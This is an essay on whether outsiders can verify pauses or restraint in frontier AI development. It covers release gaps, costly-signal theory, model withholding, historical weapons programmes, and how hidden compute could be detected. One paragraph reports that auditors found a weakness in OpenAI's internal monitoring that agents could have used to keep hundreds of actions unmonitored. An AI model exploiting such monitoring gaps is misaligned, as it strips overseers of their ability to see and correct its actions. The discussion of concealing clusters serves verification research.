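In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train the new model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips. If the report is right, the long wait was an ordinary delay caused by those problems rather than a decision to hold back.

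The apparent length of the gap also depended on which releases people counted. DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025 and followed it in August with V3.1, which combined step-by-step reasoning with the abilities of its general model. An observer waiting for a model called R2 would have seen a long silence, even though the company was regularly releasing substantial models.

A model can be unavailable in Europe while Americans are already using it. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

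The study counted 68 delays and missing releases and attributed 56 of them, or 82%, mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data, and models that handled images, sound or live video had more trouble than those that handled only text. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, poor support for local languages or a product that wasn't ready. The researchers relied on public sources to identify these causes and call their attributions tentative. Companies may also prefer to blame regulators for delays that had other causes.

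In 2024, people in the EU had to wait 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model on Epoch AI's capabilities index. European programmers could use the model through the API from the day of the American launch. Anyone who checked the American market or the API could tell that Anthropic had not halted its work.

That comparison is the easiest way to rule out a training pause. If a model is on sale in one country and missing in another, its developer has finished training it, and the gap must be due to the second country's rules or the company's plans for that market. This check doesn't work when a gap appears everywhere at once. Regional gaps are also becoming rarer. The study found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, though companies did limit several specialised models to selected users.

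In a last example of a stoppage unrelated to safety, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, in September 2026 because heavy use of Astra had left it short of computing power. At about the same time, Altman told staff that OpenAI might seek a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported the two as separate matters. An outsider who saw only that OpenAI was turning customers away might have mistaken the halt for caution.

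### Three pauses nobody saw and five gaps that were not pauses

| Case | What stopped | What continued or came out meanwhile | When it began and ended | When and how the public learned | Visible in the release record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first halt | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; the largest run for longer | Smaller runs, other research, all products | After the July break-in; largest run restarted 28 August 2026 | 18 August, from OpenAI | No |
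| Anthropic's halt | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Other training; several new models that quarter | Several weeks after incidents disclosed in July 2026; some environments still on hold in September | About 1 September, from Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI's second halt | Training, testing and tool use by its strongest models | ChatGPT and the API; launch of GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Start on 25 September and end on 23 October, from OpenAI | No |
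| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Withheld from September 2026 | 28 September, from The Wall Street Journal, then OpenAI | Barely |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Release planned for July | Work on GPT-5, launched in August | July to 5 August 2025 | July, from Altman | Yes, because OpenAI had promised it |
| Claude Fable 5 | All access | Older Claude models | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 12 June, when the model went offline | Yes |
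| DeepSeek's R2 | Launch that the press expected by May | An improved R1, V3.1 and other models | From May 2025 | During 2025, from press reports | Yes, if one counted by name |
| EU and UK delays | 68 regional releases | The same models in the United States | 2018 to 2026 | When each model launched in the United States | Only in Europe |

The release cadence showed none of the three completed training pauses. The five gaps in the lower rows, counting the regional delays as one, were not training pauses. Two came from OpenAI withholding models it had already trained, which is a different kind of restraint. The others came from a government order, technical trouble and, for the regional delays, mostly data protection law.

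So an observer who equated gaps with pauses would have been wrong every time, both by inferring pauses that hadn't happened and by missing ones that had. There are too few cases to estimate a reliable error rate, but the result is consistent with how labs work. Months of testing and internal use separate training from release, so a short halt in training is unlikely to produce a recognisable gap between releases.

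Outsiders learned of all three pauses from the companies themselves, usually late. OpenAI announced its two-week halt after it had ended, and Anthropic announced its pause after resuming most of its training. Only OpenAI's second halt and the hold on its largest run in August became public while there was still something to inspect, and for the second halt that period lasted six days.

### How people responded

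Some people welcomed the pauses as proof that companies would stop when they had reason to. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August halt a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Axios reported that she thought pacing was less about a fixed delay than about labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. On that view, a short pause can be long enough. But to judge whether it was, outsiders would need to know what standard the lab had set and whether it had met it, which is harder to find out than the dates of the pause.

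Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, also considered OpenAI's effort legitimate. He also gave a practical reason for it, which was that more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. If he is right, a company can have a selfish motive to pause. That makes a real pause more likely, but weaker evidence of how the company would behave if its staff were content.

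Others wished that the companies had acted sooner. Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher writing under a pseudonym, asked whether the pauses were a success for *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked for a way to slow development if necessary. Roon added that next time the companies should pause before losing control of anything. All three pauses followed an incident, though by August OpenAI was also worried about what Astra could do.

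Some reporters were wary because of the commercial setting. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and Nolan described them as competing to look the most careful about safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face break-in, which made it hard to judge whether its new safeguards were adequate.

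Slowing down also met opposition. In late September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", since it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there, Condon reported. The chief executives' calls for a slowdown also helped bring about an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. A company considering a longer pause therefore had to think about its government and the courts as well as its customers.

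Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Outsiders could not have predicted what would trigger a halt in 2026 or how long it would last, and the companies' own statements were almost the only evidence that training had stopped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for tools to coordinate pacing between labs and countries.

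Even specialists with privileged access had to take some of OpenAI's claims on trust. METR and Redwood Research, which tested OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using. Reuters reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes when the findings came out on 22 October. At that time, the public still believed that OpenAI's training was on hold.

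## When withholding a model is evidence of restraint

Nearly all the evidence for the training pauses of 2026 came from the companies themselves, and any company can announce a pause. The announcement is more convincing alongside an action that a company with something to hide would find too expensive to copy. Giving up sales of a finished model might be such an action. In this section, restraint means choosing not to release a model that is ready. It is hard to tell a lab that holds a model back out of caution from one that wants to exploit it in private.

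### Four kinds of costly signal

Governments have long had similar trouble convincing each other that they mean what they say. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies research on that problem to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it. Toner was the center's director of strategy and also sat on OpenAI's board.

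"Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals" defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will cost the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender doesn't keep its word. It describes four kinds, which differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the sender's later behaviour changes it.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Does later behaviour change the cost? | AI example |
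|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Keeping accounts of how data centres use their AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

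Reducible costs are the least familiar kind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a government that builds bomb shelters to show it is ready to fight. The shelters cost money up front but reduce losses in a war, so a government that does fight recovers part of the expense.

The general definition fits tying hands best, because a sender that ties its hands is penalized only if it breaks its word. A sender bears sunk and installment costs whether or not it keeps its word, so they can't deter it from breaking a promise, though its willingness to bear them may show how much it cares.

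### Anthropic's delay of the first Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner took one of their main examples from Anthropic. The company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but did not release it until March 2023. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes their interpretation that, by waiting until another company had a similar product on the market, Anthropic showed it wanted to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. They classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost, which it could not recover later. In their view, Anthropic was trying to encourage responsible habits across the industry rather than win a larger share of the market.

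They contrasted this with the system card that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4, also in March 2023. Researchers liked the card, but it did less to persuade people that OpenAI was committed to safety, because ChatGPT had come out four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous "research preview" of technology that its customers were already using. Its success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. Observers therefore paid more attention to the ChatGPT launch, which OpenAI had not intended as a signal, than to the system card, which it had. One of the general lessons in CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* is that not all signals are intentional.

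In a February 2026 podcast interview, Amodei said Anthropic had feared that releasing Claude would start an arms race, and he called the decision to withhold it "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). NDTV reported that the company lost a market lead as a result.

What a sacrifice reveals about a company's intentions depends on how much the company expected to lose. Even OpenAI did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than it was by holding Claude back in 2022. By the time it was obvious how much it was giving up, the race had started, and Anthropic may have spent the remaining months before Claude's release on ordinary preparation. The delay is still reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders worried about racing in 2022, but it is weaker evidence that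 they would give up a sum they knew to be enormous.

### The dispute at OpenAI

Altman objected to the paper soon after it came out in October 2023. In an email to colleagues, he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", according to Futurism. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) reported that Altman feared regulators would take a director's criticism as a sign of deeper problems. Toner told the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions.

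Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board. People familiar with the directors' thinking said he misrepresented some directors' views to others, telling some of them that another director, Tasha McCauley, had said Toner obviously had to go. McCauley disputed that description. An OpenAI spokesperson said this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Altman reportedly described his approach as "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative.

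On 17 November the board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

The paper was only one cause of the dismissal. The directors had begun discussing Altman's removal earlier that autumn, and they worried that a public apology about the Toner affair would make the affair look like the only reason. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whom Willison quotes, thought the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. In Gwern's view, her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority on a board that had been unable to agree on new members, and he could have used that majority to appoint allies.

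Altman objected that a comparison favouring Anthropic could hurt OpenAI with a regulator. Whatever his motives, this suggests that a reputation for restraint is valuable. Such a reputation can also attract staff. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024, complaining that management had not given the team the promised resources. He then joined Anthropic, the rival Toner had praised (Fortune, 2024).

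### What people expected of Anthropic afterwards

Many people inferred from the delay that Anthropic would, as a rule, keep up with the leading labs but not push ahead of them. A commenter in a 2023 LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing this from an employee, who said Anthropic wanted to be near the front so that its safety research stayed relevant. The commenter also noted that Claude already seemed better than anything else on the market when it came out. Others came away from conversations with Amodei believing that the company would release only its second-best models.

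In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then the top-ranked model. In another LessWrong discussion, titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commenter asked the company whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said it had no such policy and that it considered Claude 3 noticeably ahead of the competition at its release.

Critics accused Anthropic of misleading early investors and employees. Defenders replied that the company's statements had been closer to a promise to stay on the frontier than to stay behind it, and that Claude 3 was not far ahead of GPT-4. They could argue about this because Anthropic had not published a promise that either side could check. In the CSET paper's terms, Anthropic had incurred an installment cost without tying its hands.

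Anthropic did bind itself, to some extent, with its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

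Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. A week earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, had reported Amodei admitting that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) described as public goals that it would grade itself on, "rather than being hard commitments". The company also said it would publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

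Anthropic gave several reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

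Anthropic pointed out that it could have kept the old commitment on paper by defining the higher levels leniently, which would have been less honest. It also said the earlier policy had led it to build stronger safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks.

The change, though, made the company harder for a rival to predict. Under the old policy, a lack of safeguards should have led to a pause, and releasing a model anyway would have broken a public promise. The company now has more freedom to continue, and it had also shown that it could rewrite the rules before they became too burdensome to follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July. The halts in training later that year showed that Anthropic would still sometimes stop, but they did not restore the old promise.

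### When a costly signal works

A costly signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones when the benefit of being believed is larger than the honest sender's cost but smaller than the dishonest sender's:

honest sender's cost < benefit of being believed < dishonest sender's cost

Suppose two labs, one restrained and one covert, each have a finished model that would earn 10 in sales. If a lab withholds its model and rivals believe it is acting out of caution, the lab gains 5, perhaps through better recruits, friendlier regulators or rivals who slow down. The restrained lab values avoiding the harm a release might do at 7. The covert lab doesn't care about the harm but can earn 2 by using its model in secret. These figures are illustrative.

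| | Restrained lab | Covert lab, private use worth 2 | Covert lab, private use worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value gained by not releasing | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Net cost of withholding | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Benefit of being believed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gain or loss from withholding | +2 | −3 | +1 |
| Choice | Withhold | Release | Withhold |

In the first two cases only the restrained lab withholds its model, so withholding is evidence of restraint. If private use becomes worth 6, the covert lab's net loss from withholding falls to 4. That is less than the benefit of being believed, so it withholds too. Both labs still give up the same sales, but a rival can no longer use this to tell them apart.

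A rival wouldn't know how much a covert lab could earn from private use. Suppose the rival thinks the value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A covert lab withholds its model if private use is worth more than 5, which happens half the time, and a restrained lab always withholds. The likelihood ratio in favour of restraint is then 2. The ratio would be 6 if private use could be worth at most 6, and 1.3 if it could be worth up to 20. The same sacrifice becomes weaker evidence of restraint as models become more useful for AI research, trading or anything else a lab can do in private.

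The example also assumes that both labs benefit equally from being believed. A lab covertly planning to race ahead might benefit more, because it gains most if its rivals slow down. If being believed were worth 9 to that lab, it would accept the original cost of 8.

Patell and Guest find the same weakness in a model of relations between states. They use "restraint" to mean a government's choice not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. In their model, a state is about to gain an overwhelming military advantage from AI, and its rival must decide whether to attack first. To prevent the attack, a restrained state would accept losses as large as those it would suffer in a war. An aggressive state would accept losses that large plus the value of whatever it hopes to gain by dominating the rival. So an aggressive state will match any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept,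 and the rival can't tell which kind of state it faces.

Tying hands can protect a rival even if the rival can't tell which kind of state it faces. If the penalty for breaking a promise is at least as large as the gain, even an aggressive state has no reason to break it. However, Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a state's reputation would be a large enough penalty when the prize is dominance. A company with a decisive technical lead might also stop caring what others thought of it.

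They add that intentions can change after an honest signal, because leaders are replaced or change their minds. In their model, a rival holds back only if the probability of such a change is no more than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks when that probability is above 10%. An AI lab deciding whether to slow down alongside a competitor faces a similar but less violent choice. Even if Anthropic's delay in 2022 was entirely sincere, it may have given competitors little evidence of what the company would do in 2026.

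### Whether withholding is marketing

People have suspected AI companies of withholding models for publicity since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but kept back the largest version, citing the risk of misuse. Critics accused it of generating hype, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI in writing*. OpenAI released the full model that November.

After Anthropic changed its policy, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). She also argued that Anthropic's safety policies had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as chatbot errors.

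A related charge is that a company can sell exclusivity. If only a few organisations can use a model, they might pay more for it, and others may become more eager to buy the next one. Anthropic's decision to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026 is open to this suspicion.

Tech Trenches' critical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* declines to make the marketing charge, explaining that a timeline cannot show anyone's intentions. It relies instead on the order of events, such as a call to slow down that came three days after a step towards going public. This is a sensible way to criticise a company's record, but a rival still needs to estimate the company's intentions to predict what it will do next.

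A company that withholds a model loses sales whether it sincerely fears what the model could do, enjoys the publicity, or both. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that every week of delay uses up some of the short time in which a new model is most profitable. Ball also doubted that selling to only about 100 companies could pay for a $100 billion data centre, which is a good reason to think that exclusivity earns much less than general sale.

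The marketing charge matters because publicity and exclusive sales also reduce the cost of withholding a model for a dishonest lab. In the original example, the covert lab's cost was 8 and the benefit of being believed was 5. If the lab could earn more than 3 from publicity and exclusive contracts, it would also withhold the model, and withholding would no longer be evidence of restraint. An observer should therefore ask how much of the lost revenue any company in the same position could recover, whatever its motives. Outsiders would need to see the terms of the partners' contracts to answer that for Mythos Preview.

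A cost also isn't evidence of a company's intentions if the company had no choice. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a government order, and a reckless company under the same order would have lost the same sales.

### Silent and announced withholding

When Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, the public did not know the model existed. The company gave up the benefits of releasing it, but the decision could not reassure competitors who hadn't heard of it. Anthropic did announce that it was withholding Mythos Preview, so outsiders could hold the company to its statement.

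Unlike silence, an announcement puts the company's reputation at stake. The covert lab whose private use is worth 6 gains 1 by pretending to be cautious. Suppose it has to state publicly that it isn't using the model, there is a 10% chance that someone will expose the lie, and it would lose 20 if exposed. The expected penalty of 2 exceeds the gain, so the lab is better off not lying. An honest lab can make the same statement without that risk, unless someone accuses it falsely. The announcement adds tied hands (a penalty for lying) to the lost sales from withholding the model, so withholding is again evidence of restraint.

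If the chance of exposure were 1%, the expected penalty would be only 0.2 and the covert lab would lie. The penalty also deters lying only if people impose it. Some critics objected strongly when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, but any damage to its reputation did not prevent one of the largest share sales in history nine months later.

A heavy penalty for lying would not necessarily stop the secret work. If private use were worth 12, more than the 10 in lost sales, a lab would profit by withholding its model even if nobody gave it any credit. It could say nothing and avoid the risk of being caught in a lie. The restrained lab in the example would lose 3 by withholding silently, so it has good reason to announce its restraint. If honest labs could do this easily and convincingly, the labs that stayed silent would look more suspicious.

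A cautious lab may have reason to keep quiet about a model it is withholding. If it announces that the model is too dangerous to sell, rivals learn that such a model is possible, which may encourage them to build one. Physicists withheld their fission papers in 1940 for the same reason, and explaining this publicly would have defeated their purpose.

A company that says it won't sell a model has not promised to stop using it. Anthropic openly restricted the release of Mythos Preview but disclosed that its own staff were using the model for research. A rival could believe everything in the announcement and still conclude that it had to keep up.

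## Why silence from a state programme says less

A company that withholds a model loses sales, whatever its reasons, but a government loses none by withholding a model it never planned to sell. This is why the observer in the earlier example learned nothing from a state programme's silence. In this section, restraint means choosing not to train or scale up AI systems or, in the historical cases, choosing not to make or keep weapons.

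### What replaces customers

State programmes depend on public money, and the ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs who control it want results. But these officials can use a system without showing it to anyone else. An AI model that finds flaws in foreign computer networks, for example, is worth more to an intelligence agency if the networks' owners don't know it exists. The claim that states need never deploy their systems is therefore true only if "deploy" means public release. A programme can be a complete success without outsiders ever seeing it, though it will probably lose its funding eventually if nobody uses what it builds.

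American law requires very few people to be told about such a programme. The Defense Department protects its most sensitive technology through special access programmes. Patell and Guest explain that the secretary of defense can waive normal reporting for such a programme, so that only the two leading members and two staff of each relevant congressional committee learn the details. For covert action abroad, the president can in extraordinary circumstances inform just eight congressional leaders, and can extend that restriction after 180 days. Patell and Guest conclude that Congress as a whole might remain uninformed indefinitely. Most legislators could therefore vote to fund a programme without knowing it exists.

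Governments can also compel secrecy in ways that companies can't. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly about its plans, whereas someone who reveals classified work risks prison. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that in the 1930s the Soviet security police housed some researchers on dangerous diseases in a former monastery and did not let them leave without special permission.

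The leading AI developers are companies, so observers have no state programme of similar size to study. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) outline how that might change if the United States starts a national project that races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Older weapons programmes offer the best evidence of how such a project might look from outside.

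### Biological weapons after the 1972 treaty

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, but the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the two superpowers removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspections when they negotiated the final text. Countries began signing the treaty on 10 April 1972.

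A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme that would use the new techniques of genetic engineering. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the sites were kept ready for a major war and could together have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

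The Soviet weapons programme didn't need customers, because Soviet scientists depended on the party and the state for all their funding. Zilinskas credits the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, an adviser to the Politburo, with winning the leadership's support. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, but that one weapon would get full support. The remark may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that he was the programme's most influential advocate.

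A top-secret order set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work. A separate decree in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the country a legitimate use for many of the same skills. The treaty deepened the secrecy. Zilinskas reports that officials classified the biological programme even more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. The treaty also had no provision for inspections, so it did not increase the risk that inspectors would find the work.

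Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, was the first insider to tell the West about it, after defecting to Britain in 1989. Zilinskas puts the defection in March and Leitenberg puts it in October. Either way, the expanded programme had by then run for more than 17 years without such a defection. A rival deciding whether to slow down its own work could not wait that long for a leak.

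Even after the leak, American and British officials had to press the Soviet government about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who had run it in their posts. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories, then let the talks on access collapse. Three of the laboratories were still closed in 2014, when Leitenberg wrote that nobody outside could tell whether they were continuing offensive work.

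### The American halt that Moscow questioned

The United States really had stopped, and it was unusually open about it. American and foreign journalists watched it dispose of its agents and munitions. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit had been superficial.

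Former Soviet weapons scientists recalled compulsory briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the American programme was continuing. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known this was false but did not necessarily tell people further down. Those who wanted a bigger Soviet programme could argue for it by saying that the Americans had closed their military sites and moved the work to universities and private companies.

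American agencies had spread a similar story themselves. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent working for the FBI and the US Army told the Soviets that a covert programme had survived. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to expand.

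Moscow's objection had some logic, whatever Moscow privately believed. Visitors to a closed laboratory can confirm that it has closed, but not that no other exists. A government that showed foreign inspectors an idle data centre would face the same objection.

### Iraq's missing records

Iraq made the opposite mistake by giving up weapons without showing anyone. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required it to surrender its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed stocks that year without keeping adequate records, and for years could not convince inspectors that the stocks were gone. The American government still believed in 2003 that Iraq had such weapons, and invaded. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles.

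*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why telling the whole truth earlier was unattractive to Saddam Hussein's government. Iraq wanted the UN to lift economic sanctions, which would stay in place if it kept denying past work. But admitting more would prove that its earlier declarations had been false, which also made relief unlikely. By 2002, new admissions would have strengthened the case for war. Braut-Hegghammer also found that the leadership had much more trouble getting subordinates to cooperate with inspectors than outsiders realised at the time.

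The missing records counted against Iraq even though it had destroyed the weapons. Suppose an inspector initially thought Iraq was equally likely to have destroyed its stocks or hidden them. If it had hidden them, it would certainly have had no genuine records of their destruction. If it had destroyed them in haste, there might have been a 50% chance that it had none. The absence of records would then make hiding twice as likely as destruction. These probabilities are illustrative, but any similar ones would move an honest inspector towards the wrong conclusion.

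Historians disagree about how much this belief mattered to the decision to invade. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Debs and Monteiro are in the first group and argue that the main aim was to prevent suspected Iraqi nuclear arms. If the second group is right, better records might not have prevented the war, though they would have given inspectors a more accurate picture.

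The Soviet Union concealed forbidden work by staying silent, whereas Iraq gave up weapons but kept records too poor to show it. A state that stopped an AI programme without witnesses would, like Iraq, struggle to prove it had stopped. Proof would be even harder for AI because a government can copy a trained model in minutes, so even a film of officials deleting it would not show that no copy remained.

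### Chips, power, buildings and specialists

States have to do their AI training somewhere, so a search for the equipment can partly replace the evidence that a company's releases provide. The value of a fruitless search depends on how well the state could hide the equipment. If a search would find a hidden data centre 80% of the time, finding nothing is five times as likely when there is no such centre as when there is one. If the search would succeed only 20% of the time, finding nothing is just 1.25 times as likely.

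Chips are the easiest part to count because TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips and only three firms make the fast memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million such chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

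They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. The limit is generous, since a million chips would fill ten data centres of 100,000 chips each. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has publicly identified the sites of only about 15% of the chips, or three million, though it looked only for large facilities.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts (MW), based on Nvidia's figures for its servers. That load would be hard to conceal on a public grid, but a state could generate the power itself. The United States has at least 100 naval reactors, some of which produce more than 100 MW of electricity.

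The state could also divide the work. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, which together would match the large cluster. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but they argue that a government determined to break an agreement could easily tolerate an efficiency loss of, say, 30%.

Data centres become harder to recognise as they shrink, mainly because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary. One with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. The table below summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, with a wider power range for the largest site to cover other estimates.

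| Size in H100s | Power needed | What an observer might see | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | Very large cooling and power equipment | High; difficult to hide, though not impossible |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | Fairly high unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
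| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

The 10 MW boundary comes from a single open-source project that trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner hides the site, although they call their evidence on concealment thin. They leave out ordinary gaming chips and the legal obstacles to searching another country.

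A cluster in that range could train a large model. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s. At Scher and Thiergart's rate, those chips would draw about 21 MW.

Detection also gets harder over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that, each year, chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three. If both trends continued for two years, a training run that needed 130 MW at the start would need less than 6 MW at the end, and a state could hide it in a building that satellites tend to miss. But that run would only reproduce a two-year-old level of capability. A state that wanted to keep up with the leading companies would still need a very large cluster, which would be harder to conceal.

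### Data centres under the sea

Some researchers worry that a state could put its chips on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. They estimated its power needs at 150 to 200 MW, more than Scher and Thiergart did, because they allowed for network switches and possibly denser hardware. Existing undersea cables can carry several times that much power, and cold seawater makes cooling easy.

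Repairs are the main obstacle. Meta's Llama 3 training run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians fix many of these faults by unplugging a part or cleaning dust off a fibre, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A state could install enough spare equipment to work around the failures, but this would make the project much slower and more expensive.

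Once the cluster was running, outsiders would struggle to find it. A cluster 35 metres deep in a moderate current would warm the surface by less than 0.3°C, which is within normal variation. An underwater microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it, which usually means inside the other country's territorial waters. Even then, it might pick up only an electrical hum that could equally come from a ship or a wind farm.

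Construction would be easier to spot, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the heavy power cables, and satellites can follow them. Repair vessels would also have to keep returning to the site. Teague and colleagues consider the seabed an unlikely choice partly for these reasons and partly because a state has better options, such as a mine or an ordinary-looking factory. Their finding is therefore less reassuring about sites on land than about those at sea.

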